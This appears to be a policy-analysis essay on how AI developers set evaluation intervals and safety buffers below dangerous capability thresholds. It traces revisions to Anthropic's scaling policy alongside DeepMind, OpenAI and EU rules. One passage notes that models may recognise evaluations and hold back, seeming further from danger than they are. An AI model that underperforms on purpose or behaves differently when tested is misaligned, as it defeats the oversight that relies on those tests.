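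Some forecasts of leading models' test scores have been fairly accurate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by the beginning of 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic listed scores of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The forecast was six or seven points too high, which is respectable for a prediction made a year ahead. It is harder to judge whether that is accurate enough for setting a buffer, because near the top of a test a few points can correspond to a large multiple of effective compute.

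Hacking ability has been less predictable. Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given 30 tries at each. It also showed signs of abilities that Anthropic had not expected until later. Two other models similarly exceeded AISI's trend for hacking tasks.

When developers have too little data to fit a curve, they can ask experts for forecasts. After testing Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's teams estimated how likely the model was to trigger a warning after three more months of better elicitation and no further pretraining. They put the chance at about 30 percent for autonomy, 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 percent for cyberattacks. But the forecasters may not all have been answering the same question, since at least one was considering the warning thresholds Anthropic might set for the next round.

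By version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic required informal forecasts of how a model would do on the same tasks when the next round of tests began. It hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk. The company can check them a few months later, which gives them an advantage over a claim of 6x. If it published a long record of forecasts and results, outsiders could at least see how large its errors usually were.

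### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, its first use of them for any model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that the model could do this. It applied the protections because, as it wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger standard.

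Three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold not to need these protections. But it had seen some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and decided after that launch to protect its next leading model whether or not the tests showed a need. The protections would then be in place before they were needed, and the company would get some practice using them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

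On the evidence available, Anthropic made a good decision by strengthening its safeguards while it was still studying whether the model needed them. But this isn't evidence that it had a 6x buffer. When it released the model, Anthropic thought it might later remove the protections, and it explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. A company that can't tell which side of the threshold a finished model is on also can't establish that a weaker model was 6x below the threshold.

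### Automated AI research and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had planned to rule this out by showing that a model scored below preset levels on a series of AI research tasks. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

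According to the system card, none of the 16 believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with improvements expected in the near future. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

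The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 50 percent within three months. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 30 percent, they would all have answered "unlikely". METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have led people to give lower answers, and recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1 percent.

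METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Some of that evidence became available only after release, so it could not have helped a company decide whether to continue a training run.

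METR also questioned whether the threshold was in the right place. AI systems might carry out all the experiments and engineering while people chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation by Anthropic's definition, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously. In that case, a test placed exactly 6x below AI R&D-4 would be less than 6x below the point where the danger begins.

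### A warning line that moved

One of Anthropic's biology trials shows how much a model's estimated distance from danger can depend on where the company sets the threshold. Experts with PhDs used a model to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol. Anthropic had earlier registered an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal of growing capability. By February 2026, after further analysis and advice from experts, it had lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

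| Model used | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Distance from old line (4.5) | Distance from new line (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

All three models stayed above both the old and new lines, so moving the line didn't change any verdicts, but it more than tripled the distance between Claude Opus 4.5's result and the line. The experts may well have been right that the old line was too cautious, and the 2023 policy allowed for this. Even so, a company that can move the line this far after seeing several results did not know how far below danger it had set the original line.

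The average number of failures also falls as the number of days allowed rises. Extra time might account for some or all of the difference between the models, as Anthropic partly acknowledged. A prediction of when a model would reach 1.8, extrapolated from these three results, might therefore reflect the change in time allowed rather than a change in the models' abilities.

### From a warning to a failure to rule out danger

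Under Anthropic's original rule (Anthropic, 2023), the company had to act only after a test produced a warning. By version 2.2, it had to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period when it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is safer in principle, because poor tests then lead to more protection instead of less.

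The size of the buffer depends on how accurate the tests are, because the buffer must be at least the interval multiplied by the largest likely error in the estimated distance. With a 4x interval and estimates accurate to within 1.5x, the developer has to act when a model appears to be 6x below danger, as under the 2023 rule. If its estimates are accurate only to within 5x, it has to act at 20x. A fixed 6x buffer is therefore right for only one level of test accuracy. The required buffer also grows as tests become less informative, which seems to happen as models approach the thresholds.

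This would be a good way to set a buffer if developers published how large their errors might be. Anthropic gave neither an error factor nor an estimated distance in effective compute with its decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Under the first policy, an outsider who saw the results could check whether a model had passed three tasks out of five. It is much harder to check whether a company is confident enough, and a company that wants to continue can accept weaker evidence without changing any published number.

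Another problem is that tests for ruling out danger stop working as models improve. Such a test has to be easy enough that failing it is convincing, so models will start to pass it well before they are dangerous. Anthropic reported that its automated biology tests for the next safety level could mostly no longer rule out danger for Claude Opus 4.6, though the model's high scores did not show that it was dangerous. On an older pair of virology tests, Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as ruling out the ASL-3 threshold and a score above 80 percent as indicating that the model had reached it. Scores in between called for more testing. Anthropic did not estimate how much effective compute separates the two scores.

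Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, and a model that holds back will seem further from danger than it is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations.

Anthropic found a practical way around the uncertainty about the AI R&D-4 threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely entirely on its judgment about the threshold. This works well when the safeguard is a report, because an unnecessary report wastes little effort. Stopping training costs far more, so a company has much more reason to insist on proof first.

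By July 2026, in version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. A numerical buffer requires that detail, because nobody can measure the distance between a warning test and a threshold until both are defined. Anthropic has continued to reach verdicts without such a buffer, finding that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not reach its higher thresholds for biological and chemical weapons or for autonomy. By then, the autonomy threshold had risen from AI able to replace one entry-level employee to AI able to replace, or greatly accelerate, whole teams of leading researchers, so the finding doesn't show how far Claude Opus 4.6 had been from the old threshold.

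### Whether smooth progress makes rough estimates good enough

In its 2024 disclosure, Anthropic argued that relying on rough predictions posed minimal risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it said quantitative predictions might become necessary. The argument is sound when a model is far from danger. The table shows what happens if a developer estimates that distance at three times its true value and then increases effective compute by another 4x.

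| Estimated distance from danger | True distance | After another 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | 33x | 8x below danger |
| 30x | 10x | 2.5x below danger |
| 12x | 4x | At the danger threshold |
| 6x | 2x | 2x past danger |

A developer with estimates this rough can safely continue at 100x or 30x, but it has to stop before its estimate falls to 12x. Smooth progress therefore supports using rough estimates with a wide buffer, but not with a 6x buffer, which allows for an error of only 1.5x.

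A smooth curve also shows how fast a score is rising, but not which score is dangerous. Even if Anthropic had predicted the exact number of critical failures in the next virology trial, it would still have had to decide whether to set the threshold at 4.5 or 1.8.

Progress also tends to look smoother on average than it does for any single ability. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded almost no change on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, where the score went from 80.9 to 80.8 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, which tests reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, the score rose from 37.6 to 68.8 percent. The software test may have been close to its ceiling, which would explain part of the contrast. Still, a developer tracking only that test would have seen no progress, while one tracking the average would have missed the size of the jump on ARC-AGI-2. A dangerous ability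 could follow either pattern, so a developer that relies on smooth progress has to check for it in the specific tests it uses as proxies for the danger.

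## How the rules were revised between 2024 and 2026

Anthropic dropped its fixed 6x buffer in October 2024, thirteen months after announcing it. Google DeepMind removed its multiples in February 2025, and OpenAI removed its 2x interval in April 2025. Anthropic kept its 4x trigger for full tests until February 2026.

| Date | Policy | What makes a test or report due | Margin below danger |
|---|---|---|---|
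| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | 4x effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | Informal forecasts, no multiple |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Regular tests, more often if progress speeds up | Adjustable alert threshold, no multiple |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | A new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold | No multiple |
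| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | A public report every three to six months, plus extra analyses of much more capable models | No multiple |

Anthropic says it made these changes mostly because it learned from experience that deadlines led to rushed tests, fixed methods quickly became outdated, and one company can't hold back alone. Critics think the company weakened its commitments as they began to restrict it. Anthropic has left the fullest record for judging between the two accounts, because it kept a changelog and disclosed its own lapses.

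### A round of tests that finished three days late

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it disclosed where it had fallen short of version 1.0. Its latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without revising the policy, although an ambiguous passage arguably required them to revise it. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of many answers. The fourth lapse was the missing evidence for the 6x buffer in one domain. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

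The three-day delay was harmless, because effective compute grows by only about 2 percent in that time at 9x a year and by less than 4 percent at 81x. The missing techniques could have mattered far more. Davidson and colleagues had found in 2023 that step-by-step reasoning was worth over 9x in effective compute on many benchmarks, so a test without it could understate a model's capabilities by more than the whole buffer. The omission was tolerable in 2024 because Anthropic's models were still far from the thresholds.

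This comparison supports Anthropic's main argument for doubling the calendar interval to six months, which was that its teams should not have to rush. The teams had used the three extra days to improve their elicitation, and one thorough round can easily be more useful than two hurried ones.

A longer interval also lets models improve more between evaluations, though. To define a threshold for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic estimated how fast effective compute had grown at the frontier between 2018 and early 2024. It counted 4.2x a year from larger training runs, 2.8x from better algorithms and, as an informal estimate, 3x from post-training enhancements, which multiply to about 35x a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six, so the new interval alone would have used up nearly all of the old 6x buffer.

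Anthropic also wrote that testing should ideally finish within about a month of coming due. By the end of that month, the total would be 8x.

The 4x trigger would not have prompted an evaluation sooner, because Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining. Without the post-training gains, its figures imply that effective compute grows about 12x a year, so a 4x increase takes almost seven months. The 3x for post-training is little more than a guess, and the total is an average over six years, so the true figure for 2024 may have been lower. But if Anthropic believed its own estimate, it had a reason to widen the safety buffer when it lengthened the evaluation interval.

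Anthropic could also have solved the deadline problem without doubling the interval. Version 1.0 implied that each round had to finish within three months of the last one, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. Version 2.0 instead set when a new round becomes due. The late round would probably have complied with that change alone.

### From a fixed buffer to a judgment

Version 2.0 replaced other fixed methods too. Testers now had to match the effort a realistic attacker would make, using similar tools and resources, instead of spending 1 percent of a model's training compute on elicitation. The board no longer approved the tests in advance, because Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer now decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold, and would tell the board and the Long-Term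 Benefit Trust before releasing it.

Later experience supports the claim that fixed tests age quickly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by the time of its February 2026 Risk Report, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. A board that had approved those tests in 2023 would have had to replace most of them.

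Anthropic still required a full round of tests once a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one, which it defined as a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of post-training gains. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the officer could also limit the next increase in effective compute to less than 4x until stronger safeguards were ready.

This improved on the original rule in one respect, because it tied the size of a step to the distance from danger. Suppose a model appears to be 3x below the threshold, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. The true distance may then be only 2x, so the next step has to be smaller than 2x even if training pauses during the tests. A standard 4x step could take the model to twice the threshold. But the rule left the decision to the officer, who "may choose" a smaller step, and Anthropic gave no formula for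 its size.

Some revisions changed the thresholds themselves. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that succeeded at half the autonomy tasks would have required ASL-3 protections. From October 2024, the same ability was only a checkpoint that required more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic no longer thought this ability justified ASL-3 protections, and said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were. That explanation is plausible, since the 2023 policy had called the tasks placeholders, but the change also removed a requirement that later models would have triggered.

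In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time models reached the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't fit neatly into levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The objection is reasonable, but without the earlier promise, the tests may not be written in time to give warning.

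Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and first applied its ASL-3 protections. It narrowed those protections so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. That argument may be right, but a company that narrows a requirement a week before it has to meet it strengthens its critics' case, whatever its reasons.

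The same episode is also the best evidence that the policy could constrain Anthropic, which complied this once with a somewhat reduced version of its commitment. It applied the ASL-3 protections without proof that the model needed them. In its later account of the policy's successes, Anthropic credited the rule with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

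### What critics and Anthropic staff argued in 2024

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared AI companies' safety commitments, found a gap in the new schedule. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model had reached either trigger but didn't specify how often, so the six-month trigger did not strictly set a six-month deadline. A member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team replied that the objection contradicted itself, since the policy already called for a full assessment every six months. Another commenter thought the policy's intention was clear but its wording was not, because it didn't specify when staff had to check or when they had to finish.

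Stein-Perlman agreed about the intention, but he complained that he couldn't tell people comparing the companies that this one had made a clear commitment. He also said the policy failed what he called the LeCun test. A policy passes if it would still constrain a company run by someone like Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears about AI's dangers are exaggerated. Few company policies would pass, but an agreement between rival states would have to, because some of the people carrying it out may not believe in the danger.

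He also accused Anthropic of treating a danger threshold as a mere warning, because version 1.0 had used a 50 percent score to define an ASL-3 model and the report on Claude 3 Opus used the same score as a warning line. The employee answered that staff used "yellow line" for the score above which they could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, so the two documents differed only in terminology. A third participant reread the text and concluded that the 50 percent definition covered a whole class of tasks, and that the five listed were only examples. On that reading, Anthropic had not changed its threshold, but it had either chosen a poor warning test or thought those five tasks unusually easy, and it had not explained which.

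Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and apologised. It had taken several well-informed readers to work out whether the published rule contained a buffer at all.

An analyst at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses companies' risk management, objected more broadly that the policy had become less specific, when he had expected it to become more specific as the science advanced. He thought that without numerical thresholds, a company under competitive pressure could keep changing the standards it had to meet. Others replied that version 1.0 had not been very precise either. One critic of the new security rules eventually accepted them, reasoning that nobody yet knew which safeguards would matter most and that a company bound to specific ones might waste its effort. The critic also thought a strong version of this looser approach would need outside auditors.

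The two sides disagreed about whether such auditors existed. An Anthropic employee argued that no third party could yet do the job. A METR employee conceded that METR had limited staff and couldn't promise to test every company's models at short notice, but thought the companies' reluctance to share information and access was the bigger obstacle. Anthropic's later dealings with METR suggest that the METR employee was at least partly right. By 2026 METR was reviewing unredacted company documents, although Anthropic could still decide what METR published.

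### Google DeepMind and OpenAI drop their multiples

Google DeepMind's second framework, from February 2025, kept the idea of a safety buffer but dropped the 6x figure. The company would still set an alert threshold, and if progress made the buffer inadequate, it could test more often or move the threshold.

In principle, this is better than a constant, because growth between tests changes from year to year. But without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind has adjusted anything, or in which direction. The third version, in September 2025, extended safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. Version 3.1, in April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels. A level below the danger threshold can serve as a warning, but it gives a measurable buffer only if the company also estimates how much effective compute separates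 the two.

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tied testing to deployment. The framework applied to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards didn't address. These included every leading model that OpenAI planned to release, any AI agent that was a substantial advance (even if only staff used it), and a major change in how people could use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. OpenAI would rely on automated tests that it could run often, followed by slower expert studies where needed.

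Those triggers catch several improvements that a compute interval misses, such as new tools that may make testing necessary even though a model's training compute hasn't changed. But whether there is a plausible chance is a matter of opinion, whereas someone can check an estimate that effective compute has doubled. OpenAI also lost its fixed reason to test a model halfway through training, before deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI added reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release. These reviews again depend on changes in who can use a model rather than growth in its capabilities.

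All three companies also allowed for the possibility that rivals would be less careful. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar protocols. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that it announced the change publicly and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

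Anthropic's own exception had widened. In 2023, the company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. By version 2.2 of its policy, it might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, while also acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to act.

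### Version 3 replaces test intervals with reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took competition as its starting point. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

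The new policy replaces the testing interval with a publishing interval. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic had defined "notably more capable" as a multiple, but it doesn't define "significantly" that way.

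Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the current version in mid-November. It lets a Risk Report describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects this to make the reports more thorough, because staff no longer have to add recent changes at short notice. The company also put quality ahead of timeliness in 2024, when it lengthened the testing interval to improve the tests.

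Because the delays can add up, a model that staff start using the day after one report's cutoff might not appear in a report for seven months. In that time, effective compute would grow 3.6x at a rate of 9x a year, or 13x at 81x a year. The 30-day rule should lead Anthropic to disclose a much riskier model sooner, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that the model qualifies. In version 3.0, the rule for internal models covered all the dangers on Anthropic's list, including biological weapons. By version 3.4, it covered only misalignment and automated research. Staff are unlikely to build a weapon with an internal model, but someone who steals the model might, and the rule no longer covers that risk.

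The publishing deadlines do not determine when Anthropic must test its models, and it may well test far more often than it reports. It publishes a system card for each major release, and its August 2026 Risk Report describes a review that takes place before staff begin to use a model. But neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 requires a test after a given growth in compute, or at any point during a training run. The 2023 rule covered half-trained models, but the reports do not cover them until someone deploys them.

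Some of version 3 is stricter than earlier versions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. When a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out important evidence, an outside review is compulsory, and the reviewer must judge whether the omissions were reasonable. Outsiders had no comparable role under version 1.0.

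Version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause, as GovAI pointed out. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

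That leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in. It clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause in other cases, and in November 2026 it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Because such delays are voluntary, rivals and governments can't rely on them when making plans.

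### The acceleration threshold

Under the new system, Anthropic soon had trouble with its threshold for automated research, which it acknowledged had "proven difficult to operationalize". A model could meet the threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company could also meet it if AI progress became twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July.

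In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but did not show how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

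On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. If the company had already met the threshold by mid-July, the determination came almost four months late, long enough for effective compute to double at a growth rate of 9x a year or quadruple at 81x.

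Zinner compared successive versions of the investor filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. This is overshoot in the ordinary sense, and a good reason to let forecasts trigger the threshold, as Anthropic now does. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic has not specified which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and its redactions kept METR from describing the forecasts METR had seen.

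METR could at least disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Full publication would have let other experts assess whether the threshold had been crossed, but because the evidence was ambiguous, it might not have settled the question.

Under version 2.2, a similar threshold would have required at least enough security to stop theft by state-level attackers. If Anthropic couldn't provide that or an equivalent, it would have had to restrict deployment and further scaling. Under version 3.4, it has to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment and submit its reports to outside review. These are substantial tasks, but Anthropic can keep training while it works on them.

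The two thresholds are defined differently, so Anthropic would not necessarily have met the old one on the same day. Still, Anthropic removed the duty to stop about nine months before it announced that it had met the condition most likely to trigger that duty.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading company would change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expected the company to act as if the model had crossed it. He would rather see companies honour a threshold even when they think the crossing shouldn't count. Anthropic did better than his first prediction, since it declared the threshold met even though it could not identify a single model that met it. By then, however, the declaration had much smaller consequences for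 the company than it would have had under the earlier policy.

### Which changes came from testing and which from competition

Anthropic would have needed some of the changes even if it had had no rivals. It would have had to give up the precise 6x claim because it couldn't measure the distance. It would also have had to replace saturated tests and stop asking the board to approve each one. These changes follow from evidence about testing, much of which Anthropic itself disclosed.

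The need for better testing only partly justifies the longer calendar interval. Elicitation had been poor, and better tests take time, but a developer without rivals could have kept the three-month limit on growth and paused training whenever a round of tests ran late. Six months looks necessary only if training has to continue while late tests are finished.

Anthropic's best argument for version 3 of its scaling policy concerned biological weapons. The company reported a "zone of ambiguity" in which its quick tests could neither establish danger nor rule it out. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

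This is strong evidence against a rule that assumes quick and clear results, but it doesn't show that developers should stop waiting for results. If a trial takes six months and effective compute grows 9x a year, the findings describe a model with a third of the latest one's effective compute. A developer can respond by training more slowly, using a wider buffer, or carrying on and publishing its uncertainty. In 2024 Anthropic took the cautious approach of treating a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise. In 2026 it chose to carry on and publish its uncertainty, citing the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone.

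The second reason is partly convincing. The research institute RAND had judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was currently impossible to meet and would likely require help from national security agencies. A company can't keep a promise that depends on an uninterested government. Openly withdrawing the commitment was more honest than defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy. Anthropic admitted that it could have done this, but decided that it would defeat the purpose.

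Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would make the world less safe was a forecast, and the company wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The argument also depends on how much a leading company's progress drives its rivals. If rivals would advance at the same speed regardless, a careful company that paused would mainly lose influence. If they are racing to keep up with it, its decision to continue adds to the danger it cites as the reason not to pause. Anthropic now wants rules that would apply to everyone, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development.

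The end of the 4x interval is harder to classify. Anthropic had good technical reasons to doubt its measure of effective compute. But when it announced version 3.0, it explained the problems with capability thresholds and with acting alone, and gave no specific reason for removing the interval. A better measure, or a smaller interval as models neared dangerous capabilities, would have addressed the technical doubts. Anthropic could also have kept testing at every 4x increase without anyone else's cooperation, since this requires only staff, computing time and a willingness to learn the results, and doesn't require a company to stop while its rivals continue.

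## Testing steps in public rules and treaty proposals

The European Union was deciding whether to put a multiple in its rules while the companies were dropping theirs. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in that class. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives developers one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign.

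### The multiple that the EU left out

An earlier version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), nearly copied the company rules. Developers would have assessed a model during training at milestones where it might become significantly more capable. The draft's example was every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, a range that runs from OpenAI's original interval to Anthropic's. It suggested that the milestones could be further apart early in training and closer together later. This spacing makes sense for a run like the earlier 100-day example, in which the new model doesn't catch up with its tested predecessor until day 10.

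The draft also contained a kind of buffer. If results suggested that a model might reach a high level of risk before the next milestone, the developer had to collect more evidence before training past that milestone. Google DeepMind had defined its early warnings in much the same way, with an equally small margin.

The final Code has no multiple. Developers run "lighter-touch" tests at "appropriate trigger points" that they choose themselves, which can be defined by time, training compute, stage of development, inference compute, who has access to the model, or what it can do with its tools. Each developer describes and justifies its choices in a framework that it must show to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body. The experts who chaired the drafting mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*,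 but gave no reason for this change.

The list of possible triggers improves on a single multiple by including inference compute and new tools, which effective compute measured during pretraining leaves out. But it sets no maximum distance between tests, so a developer that tested at every tenfold increase in compute could comply if the AI Office accepted its justification. The lighter tests can also be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. A full assessment is required at least before a model goes on the market.

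The Code is more specific about what a safety margin has to cover. It lists three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model after its assessment
- errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, judged partly by how accurate similar assessments have been
- safeguards that fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them

The first two correspond to the later gain P and the missed ability E in the inequality used earlier, P × E × G × I < B, so a developer could use them to calculate a margin. If it tests every 2x, pauses training during the tests, and allows 2x for later gains and 1.5x for missed ability, its buffer has to be wider than 6x. With a 4x interval, the buffer has to be wider than 12x. The companies did not include a separate allowance for safeguard failure in their multiples. Such failures matter once a developer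 relies on filters or security to keep a dangerous model from causing harm.

The Code doesn't require such a calculation. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the developer decides what that means. But the rule that applies the margin is stricter than most of what remains in the companies' own policies. A developer may continue *developing* a model, as well as selling or using it, only if it has judged the risks acceptable with the margin included. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. OpenAI's 2023 policy contained a similar duty to look ahead, but neither document specifies how far.

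The AI Office sees more than the public does. It receives each framework unredacted, and before a model goes on the market, the developer must report the details of its safety margins and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The office could compare several companies' margins and learn which are unusually thin, but it may not have enough staff to do so. In July 2025 the chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

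The chairs also expected the 10^25 threshold to become a problem, because they had written the Code for about 5 to 15 developers and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested updating it as one remedy. If the Commission raised the threshold to reduce the number of models covered, some could escape the extra duties because others had overtaken them, even though their own abilities hadn't changed. This approach may suit an office with few staff, but it would be a poor precedent for a compute gate, where the limit should rise because tests found the last step safe.

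### Two attempts to fill in the blanks

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write to satisfy the Code. It restores a numerical interval, with lighter tests at each two-fold increase in effective compute. It also calls for tests after each phase of post-training, before new teams get access, before the model receives new tools or runs significant internal operations, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks. Together, these tests would catch most of the gains that a compute interval alone misses.

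METR's template includes a note telling the developer to add a justification for these triggers, but does not provide one itself. That is reasonable for a template, and METR states that the document does not represent its recommendations. But the Code requires a justification, and the companies' original policies also lacked one.

METR's sample risk levels come closer to a measurable buffer. A model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if it can solve, 50 percent of the time, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, and the second if it can do the same with 40-hour challenges. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for its own hacking tests, a model family would take about 11 months to go from the first level to the second. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would take about 19 months. The comparison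 is rough because AISI required 80 percent success rather than 50 to count a task as within reach. A developer could still use this kind of calculation to translate the gap between two levels into time and check whether its test interval was short enough.

In METR's example, a developer needs the stronger security for each level before it begins to develop a model that will reach that level. It therefore has to forecast the result of a training run before starting it, and a test halfway through serves mainly to catch a bad forecast.

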